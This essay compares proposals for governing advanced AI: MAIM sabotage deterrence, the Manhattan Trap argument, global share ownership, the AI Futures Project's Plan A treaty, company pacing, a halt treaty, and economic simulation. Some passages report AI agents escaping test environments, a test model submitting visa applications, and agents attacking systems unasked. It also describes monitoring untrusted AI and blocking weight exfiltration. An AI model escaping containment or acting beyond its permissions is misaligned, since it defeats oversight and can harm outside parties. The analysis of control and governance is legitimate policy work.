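Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers, because data centres are easy to damage. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which response, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see enough to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. Their strategy also includes keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and making more chips at home.

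To deter a state, the threat of sabotage has to outweigh a very large prize. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values success at 5 and loses 1 if rivals wreck its project. If p is the chance that they wreck it, the bid is worth making when 5 × (1 − p) is greater than p, which means when p is below about 83 per cent. A single sabotage attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success would not deter this state, but three independent attempts with the same odds would, because at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. MAIM therefore depends on rivals being able to strike repeatedly, and on the project being unable to recover from each strike by restoring a backup.

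MAIM also depends on good information. A government can detect a nuclear missile launch, but under MAIM it has to judge what a data center is being used for. It might mistakenly attack a company that was training a better coding assistant, or wait for certainty and act too late. The victim of an attack might well retaliate, particularly if people died. The proposal to agree on responses in advance is meant to reduce this danger, but rivals that trust each other too little to stop racing may also struggle to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance.

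### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a broader argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start from two beliefs that supporters of a race usually hold:

- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.
- States act rationally and understand this.

A supporter concludes that the United States must build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman reply that if both beliefs are true, China will see an American project as a threat to its survival and may go to war to stop it. They add that a system powerful enough to defeat every foreign army might also escape the control of people who built it in a hurry, and that whoever did control it could dominate American citizens as easily as foreigners.

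They conclude that the two countries do not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They face a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. An invented example shows the difference. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the two states:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
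|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 8 | 0 |
| **Race** | 5 | 2 |

A state that is sure what its rival will do should do the same. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 8 and racing is worth 5. If the rival races, holding back is worth 0 and racing is worth 2. When the state is unsure, and q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 8q and racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above 40 per cent.

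The most important number in the table is the 5, the value of racing alone. If winning the race and keeping control is worth 10 to a state and a disaster is worth 0, a 50 per cent chance of disaster makes racing alone worth 5. If the chance were 10 per cent, racing alone would be worth 9, racing would be the better choice at every value of q, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the change happens when the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. People who agree completely about China may therefore disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how likely a hurried project is to end in disaster.

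Superintelligence might not give the country that builds it first a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could decide a war and that superintelligence will probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. But a country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines might still deter an opponent with much better technology. If the advantage would be large but not decisive, rivals would have less reason to attack an American project, though Americans would also have less reason to hurry.

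The belief that states understand what is at stake seems weaker. Aschenbrenner himself expects Washington to be "asleep at the wheel" until shortly before the project begins, and Beijing could be equally slow. Rivals might also respond with something milder than war, as the Soviet Union did when it answered the American nuclear monopoly by spying and building its own bomb. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union with a few early atomic bombs, but it makes theft and imitation seem at least as likely as an air raid.

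### What a supporter could reply

A supporter's best reply is that rivals would fear superintelligence whoever built it. If China would sabotage a government project, it would presumably also sabotage a private company that was about to succeed, and the company would have weaker defences. On this view, MAIM is an argument against any American superintelligence and gives no reason to leave the work to companies.

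This reply is largely right, but a public programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI would still make matters worse. Rivals would know what the government intended, whereas they can at least hope that a company only wants to sell software. Combining the country's chips would also give rivals less time to respond.

Supporters can also argue that rivals would accept an American lead if they gained from it. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. He takes the idea from Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Closer allies would join the project itself, under something like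 the Quebec Agreement.

But nobody could make the United States keep this promise once it had a decisive advantage. Britain was an ally and had the Quebec Agreement in writing, yet it lost most of its access to American atomic work in 1946. Aschenbrenner also wants the project to stop Russia, North Korea and Iran from using their own superintelligence to build weapons, so those governments would have good reason to doubt that the project was harmless.

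A third reply is that the United States cannot safely hold back alone, because China might carry on. The table supports this when q is low. This risk is a reason to seek an agreement that both sides can verify, and to race only if such an agreement is impossible.

Finally, a supporter can accept the danger of a close race and aim for a long lead. Aschenbrenner says the project might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. This fits the racing model, in which a leader with a larger margin takes more precautions. But a long lead could also expose the project to sabotage, since rivals have most reason to attack when the project is far ahead and has paused, giving them time to act.

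### Where nuclear comparisons mislead

Both sides of this argument make comparisons with nuclear history. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) complains that these comparisons are now everywhere in American AI policy. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, for instance, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gibbons thinks the comparison helps in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. That danger is also a problem for Aschenbrenner, who holds up the American nuclear chain of command as proven, because the president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere on Earth. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this and that members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Moving control of superintelligence from a chief executive to the president would make the person in charge accountable to voters,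 but it would not by itself spread the power more widely.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading about how AI causes harm. A nuclear weapon kills when a leader decides to use it, but the harm from an AI model comes after a chief executive has decided to release it, when some users attack computer systems or try to make biological weapons. A chain of command modelled on nuclear weapons would therefore cover the project's own use of superintelligence but do little to control what customers do with the products that Aschenbrenner expects companies to sell afterwards. MAIM has a similar gap, since bombing a data centre does nothing about copies of a model that are already elsewhere.

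### What Washington has set up

The closest thing to a national project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to run an "American Science and Security Platform" that brings together computing resources, including the supercomputers at its national laboratories, and to catalogue scientific datasets for AI to use. *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (Broadband Breakfast) lists better materials, semiconductors, quantum applications and energy technologies among the mission's aims.

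The mission therefore pools government computers and data to speed up science. It does not merge the AI companies or take over their chips, and superintelligence is not among its stated aims. It is also based on an executive order, which is an instruction to executive branch officials (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*) and cannot appropriate the hundreds of billions of dollars in Berg and Ho's calculation.

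A June 2026 order focuses on security, committing the government to working with companies to protect computer systems and to stop adversaries from stealing American technology (Federal Register, 2026). heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a voluntary framework for developers, in which the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The article calls the companies "voluntold", which recalls Aschenbrenner's quotation marks around "voluntarily". But the companies have agreed at most to let the government examine their models, and each still builds its own.

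In September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In official American usage, a super intelligence company is therefore an AI company, whether or not it is close to building superintelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the administration presented an accord with the industry on the same day, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

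Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director.

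The force has no budget or statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It therefore has no legal power of its own to make a company share its chips, hand over its model weights or stop a training run. The one-page accord has no penalties or deadlines. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join. The force's leaders do have powers in their other jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments.

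The force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Stan reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

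None of this amounts to a project to build superintelligence. The companies still compete, with separate staff, chips and models. Aschenbrenner might see the accord and the security tests as early steps, since he expects gradual pressure on the companies rather than formal nationalisation. But he also predicts a merged research team at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress, and by December 2026 the government had announced neither.

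## The case for separate developers under shared limits, or for a halt

Companies could escape a race without merging if governments limited how far any of them may go, or if everyone stopped. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a smaller change, leaving AGI to companies and letting people all over the world buy shares in them.

### Shares instead of a treaty

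Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, starts from the existing arrangement, in which private companies build AI and obey the laws of their home country. He would let people, pension funds and governments everywhere own shares in these companies, including governments that the US government regards as rivals, perhaps capping any one country's share at 20 per cent. The host government could still set safety standards, block products and halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise a company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

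The model allows for one company or several, and Bostrom doesn't favor either. If there is only one, the government could restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. That version also ends in a merger, paid for by investors.

Foreign investors would want more than a promise. Bostrom suggests laws and treaties that protect the shareholders, data centres in several countries, and a technical lock. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would shut down if any six or more countries stopped sending theirs. If the American government seized the company, it might then be unable to use the chips.

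He objects to the older models mainly because they would take too long. A Manhattan Project for AGI would need enormous public funding, and the companies' current leaders and owners would resist it. A CERN for AGI would need the money and a treaty, and it would have to keep secrets with staff from many countries. Intelsat is closer to what he wants, because its members invested money and earned a return. But he wants private investors too, since rich and powerful shareholders have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Investors already trust company law, whereas a new international body could take years or decades to set up.

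Bostrom also thinks his model would be fairer than a national project. He compares them by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, shared a national project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

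This comparison works better for profits than for control. Bostrom suggests three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and would give the most powerful class to founders and other key parties. If 90 of every 100 shares carry one vote, nine carry 10 votes and one carries 1,000, the owner of the top share has 85 per cent of the 1,180 votes. He says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but the world could still own most of such a company while its founders ran it.

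Part of the plan has happened without anyone adopting it. Anthropic was private when Bostrom wrote in June 2025, and it has since sold shares to the public at $83 each, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The government's restraint is still missing, and it is the hardest part to secure. Congress passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off from American atomic work, and it could pass one that cuts off foreign shareholders. Keys held abroad would be a better guarantee, but the American government would have to allow them, and it would have least reason to do so if it thought the company's AI could decide the outcome of a war.

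Bostrom expects China to continue its own projects even if it owned shares in an American company, and hopes only that it would be in less of a hurry. He also concedes that lawmakers could not keep up with AI that improved very fast, so the government might need to put its own people inside the company. He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, when he thinks people will need to rethink government anyway.

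### Plan A: a ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which six forecasters published in July 2026, relies on a treaty instead. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, calls its new proposal Plan A and presents it as a scenario in which the American government makes wise choices and other governments behave as the forecasters think they really would.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, explains the plan stage by stage:

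1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. Each declares its chips, and the whole world pauses the training of new models while the two governments negotiate.
2. In the early 2030s training resumes under a ceiling on capability. The two countries raise the ceiling together, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek go on building separate models below it.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that is about as able as the most brilliant humans. They spend the following years using it to work on alignment, along with medicine and most other problems.
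4. Around 2040, if they are very sure that the AI is aligned, they hand some powers of government over to it. Superintelligence comes after that.

Without the agreement, the forecasters' scenario would have reached superintelligence in 2030.

The ceiling depends on knowing where the chips are. New ones are fairly easy to control because only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through chip companies' sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the forecasters' estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres and could inspect each other's centres. The chips would eventually carry software that let either government halt them, according to the same post.

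Rodriguez and Cox explain in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no world regulator. They estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

The 98.5 per cent estimate looks least secure for chips that are already hidden. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used trade and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips that probably reached China despite American export controls, some through universities and some through Southeast Asia. A sales record that ends with a reseller in a third country won't lead an inspector to the chip. But Kondi found these routes as an outsider, and inspectors with help from both governments could do better.

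### Why the hidden chips set a deadline

A government that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips would have far too few to win a race immediately. Those chips would need about 67 days to do the computing the full stock does in one day. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. If these improvements doubled each chip's output every year, the hidden chips could do after about six years what the full stock could do at the start. If each doubling took two years, reaching that level would take about twelve years.

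These rates are invented, but they show why the agreement has a time limit and why that limit depends on new ideas as much as on chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters calculate a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they want to finish the difficult alignment work before then.

They have other reasons not to wait. Arms agreements tend to break down. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten cites New START, which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. Cheaper chips and better methods might one day let a university laboratory train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not watch every university. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe AI might help prevent.

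The agreement would also have to cover economic growth. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would increase about ninefold in ten years (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). China would then have a new reason to fear defeat. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

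### Working with AI that nobody fully trusts

During the long stop in the 2030s, people would use AI that might not be aligned to find out how to align AI. The forecasters do not assume that this AI would be honest. It would run in data centres with connections so slow that copying the model weights out would take decades. Guards would search everyone leaving the data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor it and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of this would hold a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling on AI capability stays below that level.

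Companies would also have to publish their training methods, though not their model weights. The forecasters call this total research transparency. It would let outsiders spot dangerous methods, and it would make racing less attractive, because a company could not keep a discovery to itself.

In the last stage, the two countries would give aligned AI what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders would still make ordinary policy, but AI would control the nuclear missiles, for example, and would refuse a launch order given for no reason. This is meant to remove the dangers that come from people, such as coups, nuclear war and cheating on the agreement. It would solve the problem of a president who can order a launch alone, but the elected government would keep its remaining powers only because the AI was willing to respect them. If the alignment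 work contained a mistake, people might have no way to take the missiles back.

The forecasters also planned for an early collapse of the agreement. New American data centres would go up in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival power could easily seize them. If the agreement ended, each owner would destroy its chips so the other couldn't take them. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the name "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" for this.

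### Would Beijing and Washington both sign?

The forecasters think China would sign because it is behind. An agreement that forced a tie would be better for China than losing, and Chinese leaders also have reason to fear an AI that nobody controls.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that the terms that attract China would repel the United States, because China would get American algorithms and time to catch up. If Washington kept its lead instead, Beijing would see the treaty as a way to hold China back. He adds that Chinese leaders may understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to stronger AI that foreigners inspect, because the Communist Party regards technological independence as part of its security.

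A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog suggests that China could sign the treaty and then cheat. The blog's forecasters think a secret project would not be worth trying, because they give it less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. The reader answers that China would gain anyway, because the treaty would slow the Americans down. But China would also get that benefit by keeping the treaty. The objection is therefore about whether the United States should sign, and is a version of Friedman's.

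The forecasters have a weaker answer to that question. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them as saying that anyone who worries about losing control of AI or about concentrated power should prefer Plan A, "except for the people in whom the power would concentrate by default". They expect the leading AI companies to oppose it strongly. In their scenario, a wise American president overcomes this opposition, but Friedman points out that even a wise president would need Congress, the courts and the companies that own the data centres.

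He also doubts that vulnerable data centres would keep the peace. A country that could lose all its chips in a day may strike first after a false alarm, or run its chips at full capacity before losing them. The sabotage theory of Hendrycks and his co-authors has the same weakness. If the owners failed to destroy the chips in time, the race would resume with far more computing power than before the treaty. Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if verification and destruction both work reliably and secret projects are a serious threat.

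The inspection technology is not ready either. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years, while Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

According to Friedman, the forecasters individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. These figures imply a chance of about 2 to 8 per cent that it happens and remains sound for a decade. In the scenario, it has to last eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. These odds are poor, but they are not a reason to reject the plan if the other choices are worse.

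### Can governments slow down ideas?

Inspectors can't detect new training methods by counting chips. In the AI Futures Project's discussion on LessWrong, one reader argued that researchers might discover a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superintelligence. Plan A would require companies to publish such a method. The reader instead wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge.

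Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, replied that such secrecy would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to tougher rules if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another participant noted that the reader also wanted American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Both governments would then know the efficient method and could run it in secret. Secrecy would keep the method from terrorists and small companies but do little to restrain the two governments that matter most to the treaty.

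Another critic in the same discussion thought regulators would be too slow. He imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect the model has become more capable, but the American regulator has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about bias and a data centre that harms fish. By the time anyone raises the matter with the president, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. He doubted that governments could use regulation to slow the growth of knowledge to less than half its normal speed.

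This is a convincing picture of how a technical rule fails. The forecasters do expect regulators to ban dangerous lines of research, and hope that the loss of trade secrets will discourage companies from pursuing others. But Romeo Dean, one of the six, agreed on a podcast that restraining research would depend mostly on regulation. Publication may even encourage research, since many scientists want credit for their discoveries. If methods improve twice as fast as the forecasters expect, the earlier arithmetic implies that hidden chips become dangerous in roughly half the time.

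### What the companies have promised

Governments have agreed to nothing like Plan A, so today's only limits are those that companies set for themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. He came to this view because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong.

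He set out three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Only the first step was a promise, and only Anthropic made it. The second would need other companies to take part and governments to help, partly because of antitrust law.

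In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reports that the evaluators have started work. He also proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

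Anthropic has already taken smaller steps of the same kind. Parekh reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, whereas the law Amodei wants would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This may set back its overall progress by less than the length of the delay, because researchers can do other work in the meantime.

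Amodei argues that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Anthropic would itself judge when that promise applies, as OpenAI would with the clause in its Charter.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz also objects to the idea that Anthropic must stay near the front so that others will copy its good habits, since they also copy its speed. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks the example is less powerful.

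In OpenAI's proposal, published on the same day, Altman and Brockman would limit how capable AI may become and leave the companies separate, as Plan A does. But Plan A backs its limit with a treaty and inspected data centres, and a limit that companies agreed among themselves would have neither.

A ceiling also needs a measure of capability that companies can't easily game. If the limit applied to a single test, a company could hold down its model's score on that test and keep improving the model at everything else.

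The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are discussing might eventually choose such measures. It is still a plan, based on the self-regulatory body for American brokers, which has advantages that an AI body would lack. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the rules. A voluntary AI body would depend for money and members on the companies it was meant to discipline, and a company that disliked a ruling could leave. The companies would be most tempted to weaken a rule when it was about to make one of them lose its lead. Judging by the racing model, that is also when they would need the rule.

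The embedded evaluators are the most useful of these offers because they could tell outsiders whether a company is keeping its other promises. They can't force the company to keep them, which is a good reason for Amodei to want a law.

### The case for stopping

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that none of this is enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In their view, nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and a regulator or standards body wouldn't know either. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and that governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They would stop the work until researchers know how to do it safely, which could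 take decades.

Their draft agreement of November 2025 begins with the United States and China, which would lead an executive council and bring in as many other countries as possible. It divides training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

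People could go on using existing AI, but the agreement's limit on computing is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the agreement would permit, and the national project that Berg and Ho imagined would have used about 200,000 times the limit. The suggested limit for MAGIC was the same, but MAGIC's own laboratory could have exceeded it, while this draft would allow no exceptions.

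Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better methods make a model of a given size more capable. Besides tracking chips, inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to look for violations. Countries that refused to co-operate would face sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their projects.

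A low limit is hard to police. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 300 of them in one large room could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed. One such run would not produce superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows where the danger begins. But as methods improve, violations at small hidden sites would matter more, and the agreement would depend increasingly on its research ban. That ban has the same difficulty as Plan A's attempt to slow ideas, though a regulator may find it easier to forbid a field than to judge each new paper.

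Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of a halt. People would go without the benefits of better AI, including any cures it might have led to. The United States would give up its lead. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. The monitoring could also help authoritarian governments, though Scher and colleagues think the present course carries a greater risk of this. They also admit that the political will does not exist today. They expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the rule elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

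The AI Futures Project takes a halt seriously and calls it Plan S. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group's objection that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and start another dangerous race. The world would then have used up that time without gaining the alignment research that more capable AI might do. The group says people should prefer a halt if they expect the agreement to last and think more capable AI would add more danger than help.

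To address the risk of collapse, the critic of slow regulators proposed that governments destroy many of the existing chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the agreement then failed, he estimated that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would give diplomats time to revive the agreement. He also expected the world to become safer in the meantime, much as France and Germany have become friends since 1926. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips might be decisive in a world that had given up its computers, even though it would matter little in a world full of AI.

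I would put the choice between a halt and a rising ceiling down to a disagreement about two kinds of trust.

Supporters of a halt trust governments to keep a promise for decades, though the record of arms treaties is evidence against this. Supporters of Plan A trust people to keep control of AI as capable as the best human minds, which nobody has yet had the chance to test.

| Proposal | Who builds advanced AI | Who decides | What happens if someone cheats |
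|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | Boards and shareholders, within the host government's laws | If the host seizes a company, other countries can seize data centres on their soil or use their keys to stop the chips |
| Plan A | Separate companies in several countries, below a shared ceiling | The United States and China set the ceiling, and each country regulates its own companies | The other side can halt the chips, and if the agreement ends, the owners destroy their data centres |
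| Company pacing | The present companies, separately | Each company, unless governments pass a law | Evaluators can report it, but no agreed penalty follows |
| Draft agreement to halt | Nobody, though existing AI stays in use | A council led by the United States and China | Sanctions and visa bans, then disruption of the project |

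## The case for simulating alternative futures before choosing one

A government that had to choose between a halt and a rising ceiling could try only one of them. If its treaty collapsed after ten years, nobody could find out whether the other option would have lasted. Demis Hassabis argues that economic policy always has this problem, because an economy can't be rerun to test a policy under controlled conditions. When a central bank raises interest rates, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had left them alone. But people with an accurate simulator could run it thousands of times, with and without a policy, before trying that policy on the real economy.

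Economists can give cash to half the villages in a district and compare them with the rest, but they can't give half a country a different central bank. Hassabis approaches such questions as a scientist. In a conversation with his Google colleague Manyika (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says he found he worked best by forming hypotheses about the world and devising experiments to test them.

He has also spent much of his life with games. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he described them as microcosms of real situations, which people can practise many times in safety. One of DeepMind's first programs learned to play the video game Pong using only the pixels on the screen. It kept losing 21–0 for months before it began to win, but those losses affected only DeepMind. A finance minister who learned by trial and error in office would do serious damage to the country several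 times before finding a policy that worked.

A society has far too many possible futures for a computer to check them all, but DeepMind has solved other problems of that kind. Go has more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe, so AlphaGo learned which patterns were promising and used them to guide its search. Hassabis thought the same approach would work for proteins. They fold in milliseconds inside the body, so he reasoned that there must be a pattern a neural network could learn. AlphaFold learned it from about 150,000 structures, the product of 50 years of laboratory work, and DeepMind then used it to predict some 200 million more. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman suggests that learning systems might do surprisingly well even with fluids, although people find them very hard to predict.

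Predicting how an economy will behave is much harder than predicting a protein's structure. AlphaFold had 150,000 known protein structures to learn from, and proteins always obey the same physics. Nobody has comparable records for economies, and people change their behaviour when they hear what the government is planning. Societies also lack the clear objectives that led DeepMind to choose games, because people disagree about what a society should aim for.

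Hassabis has also wished for something like a joint project. He told the Stanford audience that, ideally, he would have built AGI in a research facility, "perhaps like a CERN", even if that took ten years longer. Meanwhile, researchers would have split off specialised tools like AlphaFold for society to use. An economic simulator could be one of those tools, though a company or university could build one without any merger.

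### How the procedure would work

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Economic Simulations with AI* describes a project to let policymakers and businesses "test-drive" decisions in this way. Suppose a government is considering whether to let banks lend more freely. Supporters of simulation would have it proceed in six steps:

1. Describe the present. Modellers record what households and banks earn, own and owe.
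2. Write rules for how people and banks behave, or train agents to behave like them. One rule might cover what a bank does when borrowers stop paying.
3. Run many futures under each policy. The runs differ because each has its own luck, such as a foreign recession in one and a good harvest in another.
4. Score the outcomes on a measure chosen in advance, such as the change in average household income after ten years.
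5. Choose a policy.
6. Compare real events with the runs, and correct the model or the policy.

Here are invented results for 1,000 runs under each policy:

| Outcome after ten years | Change in income | Runs with loose lending rules | Runs with strict lending rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong growth | +30% | 700 | 500 |
| Weak growth | +10% | 270 | 495 |
| Banking collapse | −40% | 30 | 5 |

The average for the loose rules is 0.7 × 30 + 0.27 × 10 − 0.03 × 40, or 22.5 per cent. For the strict rules it is 19.75 per cent. A government that looked only at the averages would choose the loose rules, even though they lead to a collapse six times as often. The difference is much clearer in the worst 50 runs under each policy, where income falls by an average of 20 per cent under the loose rules and rises by an average of 5 per cent under the strict rules.

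Even if a collapse wiped out all household income, the loose rules would still have the higher average, at 20.7 per cent against 19.45. The averages would be equal only if the government scored a collapse as −150, which is worse than losing all income. It might have good reasons to do that, since a collapse can also bring down a democracy, but someone has to decide how much worse a collapse is than the income it destroys, because the simulator can't calculate that.

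The last step may be the most useful. Suppose house prices soar in the first two years in 120 of the loose-rule runs, and 24 of the 30 collapses occur in those runs. If house prices then soar in reality, the estimated chance of collapse rises from 3 per cent to 24 in 120, or 20 per cent, and the government can tighten the rules while there is still time. It could not have learned to watch for this sign from a forecast that gave only the average outcome.

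A thousand runs may still be too few. With the strict rules, another batch could easily contain two collapses or nine instead of five. A disaster with a one-in-10,000 chance would not appear at all in about 90 per cent of batches of this size. This limitation is especially important to people who worry about human extinction. More runs reduce this sampling error but do not correct mistakes in the rules.

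Supporters can reply that a simulator can rank two policies correctly even if some of its numbers are wrong. If it overstates growth by five percentage points under both, the ranking stays the same. But the averages in the example are less than three points apart, so an error of three points under only one policy could reverse the ranking. Such an error is quite likely when one policy is new, because the modellers have no past cases of it to learn from.

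The better reply from supporters of simulation is that governments already rely on models, mostly in ministers' heads. A minister who says that looser lending will help young families is predicting how banks, builders and buyers will respond. A computer model at least lets opponents see the assumptions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants to keep its assumptions explicit and to compare its simulated behaviour with human experts, past outcomes and, where possible, live data. It aims to let people evaluate more scenarios quickly, not to replace their judgement.

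### From equations to simulated minds

The simplest simulators use equations for stocks and flows. A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as the number of people out of work, and a flow is a movement into or out of it. If U is the number of unemployed people this month and E the number of people with jobs, then next month's number is:

U + sE − fU

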